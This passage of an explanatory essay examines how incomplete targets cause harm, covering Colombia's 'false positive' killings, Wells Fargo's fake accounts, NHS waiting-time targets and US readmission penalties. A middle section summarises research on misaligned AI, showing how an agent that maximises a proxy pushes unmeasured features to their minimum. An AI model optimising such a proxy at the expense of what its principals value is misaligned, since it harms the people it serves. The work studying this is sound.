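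| Average per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive incidents | 0.010 | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| Civilians killed in them | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Real rebels killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

False-positive incidents became thirteen times as common while the army killed fewer real rebels. This alone does not prove that the rewards were to blame, because the war was changing too. Peace talks had collapsed just before the period began, and the guerrillas then withdrew to more remote areas.

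The researchers therefore looked at where the increase was largest. The army had grown so fast that it had to put colonels in charge of brigades, a job it had previously kept for generals. The researchers expected colonels to respond more strongly than generals, since promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. They also expected more murders where courts were weak, which they measured by the share of complaints against public officials in 1995–99 that concerned judicial officials.

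As expected, false positives rose more where colonels commanded and where courts were weaker. These differences disappeared after 2008, even though colonels led more brigades by then. The number of real rebels killed did not rise more where courts were weak, but it should have if soldiers were simply fighting harder and killing more bystanders by accident.

The estimated effects are modest. The model implies that there would have been about 10% fewer false positives if every municipality had had the best courts on this measure, and 6% or 7% fewer if generals had led every brigade. Either change would have altered the number of real rebels killed by about 2% or less. Comparing places cannot isolate the effect of rewards that applied everywhere, which may have been much larger, and the researchers do not claim their estimates are causal. A share of complaints is also a crude measure of a court,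 and random error in a measure usually makes the estimated effect smaller than the true one.

In areas commanded by colonels, courts also got worse during these years, and attacks by guerrillas and paramilitaries did not clearly fall. The rewards do not seem to have produced the security that was supposed to justify them.

### The peace court's count

In 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a court created under the 2016 peace agreement with the FARC, counted 6,402 victims of false positives between 2002 and 2008. Justice Info's *More than 7,800 Colombian civilians murdered by military* reports that the court raised the figure to 7,837 in April 2026. The new count covers 1990 to 2016 and uses more sources, so the two totals are not directly comparable. According to Dorado Suaza (2026), in *Colombia’s JEP increases number of ‘false positive’ killings to 7,837*, the court's president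 expects a further increase because those most responsible are confessing to killings that nobody had investigated. The Jesuit database recorded only 1,513 victims for 1988 to 2011, so the comparison of municipalities uses a small part of the total.

In April 2025 the court published its findings on a representative sample of 796 deaths that 19 army units on the Caribbean coast had reported as combat results between 2002 and 2008. It found that 604 of them, almost 76%, were unlawful (JEP, 2025).

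The court passed its first sentence for false positives on 18 September 2025. It found 12 former members of the La Popa battalion responsible for 135 murders and disappearances and ordered them to spend five to eight years on reparation and memorial projects, according to IEPRI's *Boletin JEP*. People who confess in time can avoid prison. The court's appeal section upheld these penalties in July 2026, according to El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026). Crónica del Quindio's *JEP condena a cinco exmilitares por falsos positivos en Antioquia* (2026) reports that on 13 November the court ordered five more former soldiers to do five and a half to six and a half years of restorative work for crimes against 35 victims.

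Officers who accept responsibility late can go to prison. El Espectador's *Condenan al coronel (r) Juan Carlos Figueroa a seis años de prisión* (2026) describes one such officer, a retired colonel responsible for 38 killings.

The court has since turned to more senior officers. On 19 November 2026 it named ten generals over their part in more than 2,700 killings, according to Europa Press' *La JEP señala a diez generales del Ejército de Colombia* (2026). El Espectador's *JEP identifica a diez generales como responsables de falsos positivos* (2026) adds that all ten are retired, and that the court holds they helped the crime spread across the country between 2005 and 2008.

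### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Wells Fargo's managers favoured cross-selling because someone with a current account, a savings account and a mortgage at the same bank is less likely to leave. They measured cross-selling by the number of products per household. The average was about six, and the bank aimed for eight, with the slogan "eight is great".

The bank's independent directors published their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017. It describes sales goals for branches and staff, and rankings that managers used to push those who fell behind. Leaders of the retail division called some of the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Staff who kept missing their goals could lose their jobs. An internal investigator had warned in 2004 that employees felt they could not meet the goals without "gaming the system", and that fear of dismissal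 was driving them to cheat.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, described the methods in a September 2016 order. Employees opened deposit accounts without asking customers, then moved money from the customers' existing accounts to make the new ones look genuine. They applied for credit cards in customers' names. They requested debit cards and chose the PINs themselves, and signed people up for online banking with invented email addresses.

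The bank calculated that employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card accounts that customers might not have authorised. In 2017 it extended its review to the period from January 2009 to September 2016 and raised the total to about 3.5 million, out of 165 million accounts examined. Thomas and Uminsky call all of these fraudulent, but the bank's consultants had searched for suspicious patterns and could not always tell a fake account from one that a customer had requested and never used. However, the total leaves out the years before 2009, and the bank later admitted that the misconduct went back to 2002.

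Most customers lost little money. The first review found about 85,000 deposit accounts that had incurred fees totalling roughly $2 million, or about $24 each. Unwanted credit cards could also damage a person's credit record and make a later loan more expensive. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for sales misconduct, and others lost their jobs for selling too little. The harm was far less serious than in Colombia, but the bank did damage the customer relationships that its target was meant to measure.

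The regulator, a second federal agency and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million in 2016, and the bank dropped product sales goals for its branch staff that year. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond the roughly $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017 until it improved its risk management. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. Its former chief executive, John Stumpf, accepted a $17.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail division, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation in 2023. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on growth on 3 June 2025.

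### When only one of two tasks is measured

A target can do harm even when no employee cheats. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks require the same limited time and attention, paying more for performance on a measured task draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a bank clerk puts effort *a* into selling accounts, which the bank counts, and effort *b* into helping customers with their problems, which it does not. The bank pays *s* for each unit of selling effort. The clerk also enjoys helping people, and values each unit of that at 6. Effort is tiring, and each task is more tiring when the clerk is already busy with the other. The clerk chooses *a* and *b* to make this as large as possible:

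s × a + 6 × b − ½(a² + b²) − ½ab.

At the best choice, a little more of either effort gains exactly as much as it costs, which gives

a + ½b = s and b + ½a = 6.

Suppose too that, before pay, a unit of help is worth three times as much to the bank as a unit of selling, because it keeps customers:

| Pay per unit of selling | Selling effort | Helping effort | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 + 3 × 4 = 16 |
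| 9 | 8 | 2 | 8 + 3 × 2 = 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 + 3 × 0 = 12 |

Doubling the pay triples the sales effort but lowers the value to the bank by a quarter. A manager who saw only the sales figures would think the bonus had been a success. In this example, stronger pay would instead raise the total if help were worth less than two units of selling, and paying for one task would not reduce the other if the two did not compete. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with a flat wage when an important task is hard to measure.

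Acemoglu and colleagues adapted the model to Colombia by making the second task a way of faking the first. An officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into killing civilians and passing them off as guerrillas. In the simplest case, where the two efforts do not affect each other and there are no accidental killings, the effort put into faking is

π × s × α / c.

Here *s* is the strength of the reward and *π* is how much the officer cares about it. The value of *α* runs from 0, when a fake never counts, to 1, when it counts in full, so it is higher where courts are weaker. The last term, *c*, reflects how reluctant the officer is to fake a result, whether because of the trouble involved or because of conscience.

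### When managers mistake the measure for the goal

Some managers stop distinguishing between a number and what it stands for. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler called this *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In their experiments, people acting as managers tended to choose the option that raised a measure even when another served the company's strategy better. Tying their pay to a single measure made the tendency stronger, and using several measures weakened it. It persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, so pay alone did not explain it. Paul Black and colleagues later found that giving managers a measure could cause surrogation even when their pay did not depend on it.

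Surrogation differs from gaming because someone who games a number knows that raising it doesn't serve the goal. A clerk who invents an email address for a customer can hardly believe that this builds a relationship. Surrogation fits the executives better. Michael Harris and Tayler argued in 2019 that Wells Fargo's leaders had let the cross-selling figure replace the strategy of building long-term relationships. That is plausible, but investors followed the figure, so the executives also had a financial interest in it, which could explain much of the same behaviour. An American soldier quoted by Acemoglu and colleagues described the same substitution in Vietnam, where "Victory was a high body count".

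A later experiment by Choi, Hecht and Tayler suggests a partial remedy. People who helped choose the strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measure, but merely taking part in the discussion did not seem to help.

### Were these crimes by individuals?

Wells Fargo's retail leaders blamed the fake accounts on dishonest employees, whom they fired. The bank dismissed about 1% of its staff a year, a figure that included only the people it had caught. The board's investigators found that Stumpf took comfort from this figure because he thought it meant the other 99% were behaving properly.

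This defence has some merit. Most soldiers and bank clerks worked under the same rewards as the offenders without murdering anyone or forging an application, so people still had a choice. The peace court sentences individuals for that reason. But Comisión Colombiana de Juristas' *Boletin 89* notes that the court also rejected individual excess as an explanation for the killings at La Popa, because the battalion had superiors, plans, orders and controls. According to JEP Visible's *JEP imputa crimenes de guerra y de lesa humanidad*, the court found that the killings would not have happened without incentives, threats and pressure to report more deaths, or without the soldiers' alliances with paramilitary groups.

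Misconduct changed when the incentives did, which suggests that bad character was not the main cause. False-positive incidents in Colombia fell by about 95% after the government withdrew the rewards and began to investigate, even though most of the soldiers were the same. At Wells Fargo, the board's investigators found that quarterly allegations of sales misconduct rose about fivefold between 2007 and the end of 2013, and they linked the growth to goals that had become harder to meet.

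The formula for faking helps separate pressure, *π* × *s*, from the other causes. Pressure was high for a colonel who needed kills to become a general, and for a clerk who might lose a job. One Colombian colonel, who confessed to 57 false positives, said that those who missed a quota of kills were forced out or moved elsewhere. Pressure alone may only make people work harder or resign.

Opportunity lowers *c*. A clerk already had customers' details on a screen and could open an account in minutes. Soldiers had weapons they had seized and never registered, and the victims they chose were often homeless people, petty criminals or the mentally ill, who they knew were not guerrillas. Conscience raises *c*, by more in some people than in others, which explains why people under the same pressure behaved differently.

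Weak checking raises *α*. Alston cited estimates that as many as 98.5% of alleged killings by the security forces went unpunished. At Wells Fargo, the retail division's risk managers reported to the head of the division they were supposed to check. The board did not know that the bank had dismissed 5,300 people until regulators announced penalties in 2016.

Because the terms multiply, doubling both the strength of the reward and the chance that a fake succeeds quadruples the faking. If no fake ever counts, even a very large reward produces no faking. The formula is too simple to predict numbers, but it explains why the same bonus may be safe in one organisation and disastrous in another. When General Jorge Salgado took over a Colombian brigade from a colonel, he investigated its unusually high number of kills and dismissed the officer who ran what he called a "criminal machine". The brigade's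 reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

Strong rewards can also weaken the checks that catch cheating. An officer who fakes kills for rewards benefits from an ineffective local court, and Acemoglu and colleagues collected cases of officers trying to corrupt or obstruct judges. This may be why courts got worse in areas commanded by colonels while the rewards were in force.

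## When does an incomplete target do more harm than good?

Every target leaves something out. A bank can't count all the ways a clerk helps a customer, and a fire test doesn't cover everything that can happen to a wall. Yet most targets never lead to fraud or deaths, and some clearly do good. Theorists have tried to prove when optimizing an incomplete measure must cause harm, and economists have measured what happened after governments set such targets. Their results are fairly consistent, though nobody has derived a precise rule from them.

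### A model with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature has a minimum level. An agent then tries to improve the world by following a proxy that includes only some of the features. The agent in the paper is a robot, but the mathematics would be the same for a company or an army.

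If the agent pushes the proxy to its maximum and the world settles in that state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above that value, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum. This happens even if the agent doesn't dislike the omitted features or know that they exist.

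In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth quotes an informal version of this argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that chooses what to show its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. The site's value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Wellbeing is very hard to measure, so the designers maximise only revenue and engagement.

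Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and wellbeing, for a total of 16, and that no feature can fall below zero. As the designers shift resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. If they continue until diversity and wellbeing fall to zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the total drops to about 14. The proxy helped at first because the features it measured had been neglected. In their own simulation, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the site eventually lost value whichever two of the four features they put in the proxy.

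They also proved a much stronger result. The agent will eventually push the world's value below any given level, however low, if a feature missing from the target can fall low enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness means, roughly, that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or brings value below that level. It tends to hold when each feature, as it grows, yields less and less benefit for the resources it uses.

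### Neth's example and objections

Neth works through a smaller case with two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the limit on resources is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. Setting both features to about 3.32 gives the highest possible value, 6.64. If nobody can measure beauty, the proxy is x alone.

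Start from (3, 3), where value is 6. This uses only 16 of the 20 units of resources, so at first x can grow without any loss of y. After that, x can grow only if y shrinks:

| y | Largest possible x | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first unit of y adds 0.42 to x, but giving up the last adds only 0.08. Anyone who watches only x will still give up that last unit, because x goes up. Value falls from 6 to 4.25.

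Starting from (2, 2), the same proxy leads to the same corner, but value rises from 4 to 4.25. So whether maximising x does harm or a little good depends on the starting point, even when the values and resource limit are the same. Even from (2, 2), it would have been far better to stop at (4, 2), where value is 6.

Neth uses the example to criticise the original theorem. Compactness holds here, yet someone who starts from (2, 2) ends up better off, because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −5, x would rise slightly to 4.32 and value would drop to −0.68. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and it gives no reason to think they are.

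Neth also objects that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. He maps x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. The proxy still leads to the same poor corner, but compactness no longer holds. Because compactness fails in such an ordinary case, it cannot be the general explanation of why proxies do harm.

He proposes two conditions instead:

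- *Minimal Balance*: in every state that is as good as resources allow, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor.
- *Actual Balance*: at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor today, and every achievable state in which that feature sits at its floor is worse than today.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy never gives the best result. Under Actual Balance, it eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The point (3, 3) meets both conditions, since no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, while (2, 2) meets only Minimal Balance. Actual Balance requires only that the states can be ranked, and neither condition requires numerical values.

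Actual Balance seems to come close to assuming the conclusion, because once we know that maximising the proxy pushes every feature it omits to its minimum, the harm follows in a single step. The condition is still useful because we can check it case by case, by asking whether we would be worse off than now if the unmeasured feature fell as far as it can, whatever we gained in return. Neth thinks the answer is often yes, because the present state is usually at least somewhat balanced. His example is a university department that maximises its number of publications until the papers are worthless. The condition is less plausible where the measured feature has been badly neglected, as waiting times had been in England, where patients were waiting up to 18 months for an operation.

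In the example, someone who maximises x ends up 2.4 short of the best possible value, so finding out about y and aiming at the true total is worth up to 2.4.

The theory has limits as an account of real disasters, because it describes the end result of maximising a target but not how quickly that result is reached, and few people push a target to its maximum. It also covers only harm that comes from competition for resources. Diesel engines fit it well, because carmakers could save fuel by cleaning the exhaust less. The multitask model of the bank clerk also fits, with effort as the scarce resource. CFCs do not fit, because damaging the ozone layer freed no resources and they would have harmed it however large the budget.

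### When a high score is mostly error

A measure that omits nothing can still mislead if it contains errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, works out how much damage rare but huge errors can do.

Suppose that options vary in true worth between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and that a few of their scores contain enormous errors unrelated to worth. As selection becomes stricter, the average worth of the chosen options first rises, then falls back towards 0.5, because the very highest scores are due to these errors. Strict selection therefore loses the gains of moderate selection, but it is no worse than choosing at random.

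*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough guide for errors of this kind. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Very few measures in medicine or management come near that. However, many errors follow something closer to a bell curve, and in those cases strict selection keeps helping.

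Choosing by a measure can do worse than choosing at random only if the measure's errors depend on the goal. They did in Colombia, where an army unit could report an extraordinary number of kills more easily by murdering civilians than by fighting guerrillas. A general who promoted the officers with the highest counts would therefore have tended to promote murderers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that when the worst options have the most extreme errors, the loss can be unlimited, even if the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

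Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look more closely at errors that depend on the goal. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps improving the result, even though the score becomes nearly useless for telling the top options apart. They call this benign. They also construct a case in which the least valuable options are the most prone to large errors. There, the average worth of options that score above m shrinks in proportion to

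(1/m)^(b − 1),

where a larger b means that big errors are rarer. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average worth to a quarter, and with b = 5 to a sixteenth. Oddly, then, the rarer the big errors are, the faster strict selection ruins the result. This is one case built to make a point, so it proves that such a collapse is possible but not that it is common.

### The bias in famous cases

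Well-known disasters are poor data for estimating how often targets do harm. Asbestos, the heart drugs in CAST and the accounts at Wells Fargo became famous because they ended badly, while targets that work don't lead to public inquiries.

Case histories of harmful targets can't, on their own, show how often targets do harm or why. Suppose that organisations adopt 1,000 targets and 50 of them do serious harm. A historian who writes up ten of the 50 could have written the same ten stories if 500 targets had done harm. Even if all ten involved strong financial pressure, the pressure may not be the cause, because most of the other 950 targets may have involved it too.

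Comparing similar people or places with and without a target is more informative, as long as they are chosen without regard to their outcomes. England's National Health Service (NHS) makes this possible. In the early 2000s the government set hospitals strict limits on waiting times and punished managers who missed them. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe the system as targets combined with "an element of terror" and compare it to Soviet planning, which also succeeded at first. They argue that this approach assumes both that a part can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter.

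### The four-hour emergency target

From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in any week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating one. A medical student complained that staff no longer knew patients by name or condition and that "patients are referred to by their time".

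In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) investigated whether the target harmed patients. It covered every hospital in England, and nobody had recorded waits systematically before it began, so they had no untargeted hospitals or earlier period for comparison. Instead, they used the tall spike in the number of stays ending just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to stays shorter than 180 minutes and longer than 400, and extended it across the gap. By comparing the spike with the curve, they could estimate how many patients the hospitals had hurried out before the deadline.

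They then compared the patients who left after three to four hours with an estimate of how the same mix of patients would have fared without the target. Across the whole affected range, the average wait was 21 minutes shorter. For patients who left before the deadline but would otherwise have left after it, the wait was 59 minutes shorter. The 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, lower. After a year the reduction was about 3%, partly because many more of the patients had died by then anyway. The version that Gruber, Hoe and Stoye published in 2023 gives the same 21 minutes and 14%.

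Doctors did distort their decisions to meet the target, admitting about 4.6 more patients in every hundred to a ward. Treatment did not detectably increase, so many of these extra admissions were probably just a way to end the recorded wait. They raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Even so, Gruber and colleagues put the target's cost at about $43,000 for each year of life saved, assuming that the benefit lasted only a year and no further costs followed. That is around the top of the range the British health service normally accepts.

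The target led to shorter waits and extra admissions, either of which could have saved lives. Two comparisons suggest that the shorter waits mattered. The economists first split the patients into 36 groups by diagnosis. Deaths fell most in the groups whose waits had fallen most, and these were not the groups with the most extra admissions. They also compared days when the wards were full with days when they were not. On full days, the hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the target reduced deaths by about as much.

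Evidence from outside the study supports the same conclusion. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes research on more than five million English patients treated between 2016 and 2018. There was one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after they arrived. Patients who wait that long may differ in other ways from those who do not, so this evidence is weaker than a trial would provide.

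The result from the four-hour target rests on two assumptions that could be wrong. One is that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. If nurses neglected these patients to rush others out, the study would miss the harm. The economists found that when patients were close to the deadline, staff shifted attention to them only from new arrivals who were likely to stay more than three hours themselves.

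The other assumption is that hospitals did not choose healthier patients to hurry. The patients they hurried had slightly worse medical histories than the rest, which would make the target look less beneficial than it was. The study also measures the deadline's effect in departments that had already reorganised around it, so it cannot measure the effect of the reorganisation itself.

### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

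The government also limited waits for planned operations in England to 18 months by March 2001, then lowered the limit in steps to six months by December 2005. Scotland's health service followed the same policies as England's until 1999. After that, Scotland kept its own limit of 12 months, at first stricter than England's, but it did not publish each hospital's waits or punish managers who missed the limit.

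*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the change in hospital waits in England after 2000 with the change in Scotland. Relative to Scotland, England's average wait fell by 13 days, the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days, and the shortest waits grew by about a day. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so English hospitals did not shorten waits by treating fewer people. They also did not cut emergency admissions or send patients home sooner.

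Deaths within 30 days of admission also fell faster in England, by 0.33 percentage points for all admissions and by 2.1 points for heart attacks. The target should not be credited with all of this, because people do not join a waiting list for a heart attack. English hospitals were probably improving for other reasons, some of which may have shortened waits too. More money was one possible reason, but the drop in waits remained when the researchers allowed for spending.

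They also compared English hospitals with each other and found that those under more pressure from the limit both treated more patients and manipulated their waiting lists more. They measured pressure as the share of waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within three months. When that share was one percentage point higher, the hospital admitted just under 1% more patients, as the government wanted, but it also suspended about 2% more from the list and removed about 2.5% more. A hospital could suspend someone who was not medically ready or could not come on the date offered, and time spent suspended did not count as waiting.

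Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals under more pressure had higher death rates, and concluded that the removals were probably not harmful. But as they acknowledge, their measures covered only patients whom hospitals treated, and so left out people who dropped off the list and never had the operation, who are the most likely to have suffered.

England and Wales had similar policies and resources before 2001, and afterwards differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed, according to *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009). Waits fell in England relative to Wales as well, so the punishments seem to have made a difference.

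### Gaming that did harm

Some of the gaming was worse than an unnecessary night on a ward. Edwards and Black (2023) describe how emergency departments may move patients to unsuitable places just before the four hours run out. *Performance targets*, a summary of work by Hood and others, describes another type of gaming, in which managers falsify nothing but hold performance below what they could achieve to make sure they meet later targets.

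The worst documented harm was at the Bristol Eye Hospital. The government had set a limit on the wait for a first appointment, but not for follow-ups. The hospital met the limit by cancelling and delaying more than a thousand follow-ups a month. A consultant told a parliamentary committee, which reported in 2003, that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight over two years as a result. People with glaucoma or diabetes need regular checks because the damage to their sight is permanent and they may not notice it happening.

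This is almost exactly what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts. Doctors' time was the limited resource, the target covered only first appointments, and follow-ups fell because nobody was counting them. National averages could easily hide the resulting harm. A study that counted deaths within 30 days would also have missed it, because the harm was blindness.

### Penalties for readmission in the United States

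American researchers disagree about whether a hospital target killed people on a far larger scale. A patient who returns to hospital soon after going home may have been discharged too early or with poor instructions, so the share of patients readmitted within 30 days looked like a sensible proxy for quality of care. In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, under which Medicare began fining hospitals with too many readmissions in October 2012. By 2018 the fines had reached nearly $2 billion, according to AJMC's *HRRP May Have Done More Harm for Patients With Heart Failure*.

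A target for reducing readmissions could do harm because a hospital can improve its figure either by preparing patients better for going home or by being slower to take them back when they need a bed. Patients who die at home also don't count as readmissions.

UCLA Health's *Federal policy to reduce re-hospitalizations is linked to increased mortality rates* describes a 2017 study of 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 20% before the law to 18.4% after the fines began. Over the same period, deaths within 30 days of going home rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, and deaths within a year from 31.3% to 36.3%. The senior researcher, Gregg Fonarow, told ACEP Now that there may have been "thousands to tens of thousands of extra deaths".

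A rise after a policy is not necessarily a rise because of it. Yearly figures for heart failure from the American College of Cardiology help here:

| | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 23.5% | 23.4% | 22.5% | 21.4% |
| Died within 30 days of discharge | 7.9% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

Deaths rose by 0.5 points in the two years up to 2010, when the law passed, and by 0.4 points in each of the next two periods. Readmissions hardly changed before the law and fell steadily after it. If the fines had caused the deaths, we would expect deaths to rise faster once hospitals had a reason to keep patients out, but they did not. The same source gives a line for deaths "without" the programme, which falls to 6.6% by 2014. That line must be a projection, because the programme covered the whole country. It was already 0.3 points below the real figure in 2009,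 a year before the law passed, so at least part of the gap must have another cause.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) looked at pneumonia and heart attacks as well as heart failure. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, deaths from heart failure and pneumonia increased after the programme was announced and again after the fines began. Deaths from heart attacks fell after the announcement and then did not change. The researchers said their method could not establish cause. Penn LDI adds that studies by Rohan Khera and colleagues, and an official report on the programme, contradicted these findings.

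Another possible explanation is that hospitals began to treat milder cases without admitting them. The patients who were still admitted would then have been sicker on average, and more of them would have died even if their care was just as good. The evidence does not rule out some harm to heart failure patients, but the figure of tens of thousands of deaths is a guess based on a trend that began before the policy.

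### What makes harm more likely

Nearly every disaster involves strong pressure, but strong pressure also shortened waits in England. Wales had targets without serious consequences for missing them, and it improved less. In the model, pressure determines how far the agent moves towards the corner, and the first moves in that direction are often improvements. Harm becomes likely when people keep pushing after the easy gains have gone, as ACCORD's doctors did when they added drug after drug to bring down stubborn blood sugar. England tightened its waiting limit one step at a time, and hospitals were still finding real ways to meet it.

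How much harm the pressure to meet a target can do depends on the value of what the target leaves out. The four-hour target for emergency departments measured part of the goal itself rather than a proxy for it, because long waits there are dangerous. It mainly left out money and some unnecessary nights in hospital, which matter less than lives. The target at Bristol left out the appointments that kept people from going blind.

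The harm also depends on how far the unmeasured things can fall. In Neth's example, if y must stay at or above 2.5, pushing x as far as possible from (3, 3) ends at a value of 6.34, which is better than the starting point. With a minimum of zero, the same push ends at 4.25. Gruber and colleagues point out that doctors will treat a patient with a knife wound at once whatever the target, so their professional conscience acts as a minimum. Colombian soldiers in districts with weak courts faced no such limit. California's furniture standard set no limit on toxicity, and Europe's limit on nitrogen oxides applied to little more than twenty minutes in a laboratory. But enforcing a minimum requires at least a crude measurement of the thing that was left out because it was hard to measure.

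The remaining protection is to stop when things get worse. Neth considers this the most practical remedy because people need to know only whether value is rising or falling, not how to calculate it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can also keep a proxy useful by repeatedly revising it, as long as the world does not change faster than they can react. Both approaches fail when feedback comes late. Deaths after an emergency visit show up within a month, but asbestos cancers took decades to appear, too late for stopping to help people who had already breathed the dust.

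Even timely feedback can be hard to interpret, because other things also affect the outcome. American researchers had death records for every year of the readmission programme but could not agree on what they meant, because almost every hospital had become subject to the fines at once. The effect of England's waiting limits was easier to judge because Scotland and Wales had not adopted them and could be used for comparison.

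## What would people have needed to know before deployment?

It is far better to discover a harm before release than to stop it afterwards. Discovering it would have taken one letter to a regulator in some cases and a trial with several hundred patients in others, while nobody in 1930 could have discovered the harm from CFCs.

### Three states of knowledge

At release, a hidden danger may be *known but withheld*, so that someone has the evidence but the decision-makers do not. It may be *suspected but not tested*, or it may be *beyond the science of the time*, so that nobody could test for it. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a 2001 study of fourteen hazards, makes a similar distinction between "institutional ignorance", where information exists but has not reached the decision-makers, and "societal ignorance", where nobody has the information.

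| Case | State at release | Missing fact | Who could have obtained it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Known but withheld | A pilot might need over ten seconds to react to a false MCAS command | Boeing had it and could have told the FAA |
| Grenfell's panels | Known but withheld | A Class 0 panel could set a whole wall alight in minutes | The government had it from its 2001 test |
| Wells Fargo's sales goals | Known inside the bank by 2004 | Many customers had not asked for their accounts | The board, by telephoning a sample of customers |
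| Asbestos | Suspected | Death rates of long-serving workers | Factory inspectors, by tracing everyone on old payrolls |
| Leaded petrol | Suspected | Whether lead was building up in the public | Health officials, by measuring people as sales grew |
| Diesel cars | Suspected | Nitrogen oxide emissions on the road | Regulators, by driving cars with analysers on board |
| Colombia's rewards | Suspected, after Vietnam | Who the dead really were | Civilian investigators, by examining a random sample of reported kills |
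| Encainide and flecainide | Not tested | Deaths on the drugs and on placebo | The manufacturers, with a randomised trial |
| California's sofa foam | Not tested | Whether treated foam slows a fire in a real chair | State officials, by burning whole chairs |
| CFCs | Beyond the science | Chlorine from the gases destroys ozone | Nobody before the 1970s |

For the heart drugs and the sofa foam, the untested question was whether they provided the intended benefit, rather than whether they caused a suspected harm. The table omits torcetrapib because its trial revealed the extra deaths before Pfizer could sell it.

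An unknown danger can become a suspected one while the product is on sale, as happened in 1974, when chemists began to suspect that CFCs damaged the ozone layer. "Withheld" covers results that were forgotten as well as those that were concealed. Boeing kept its simulator result from the FAA, whereas British officials seem to have forgotten the 2001 fire test.

Only one of the ten dangers was unforeseeable. The share may be higher among harmful products in general, since an unforeseeable harm leaves no one to blame and may attract fewer inquiries. The European Environment Agency describes another such case, diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. It caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters, which no one had expected.

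### What a trial can rule out

Suppose that none of the n patients in a trial suffers a particular harm. If the true risk to each patient is r, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution of

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if no events occur in n people, we can be 95% confident that the risk is no more than about 3 in n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied this rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100.

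To rule out a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000, a trial needs 30,000 patients and no cases among them. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* puts the number closer to 50,000 for 99% confidence.

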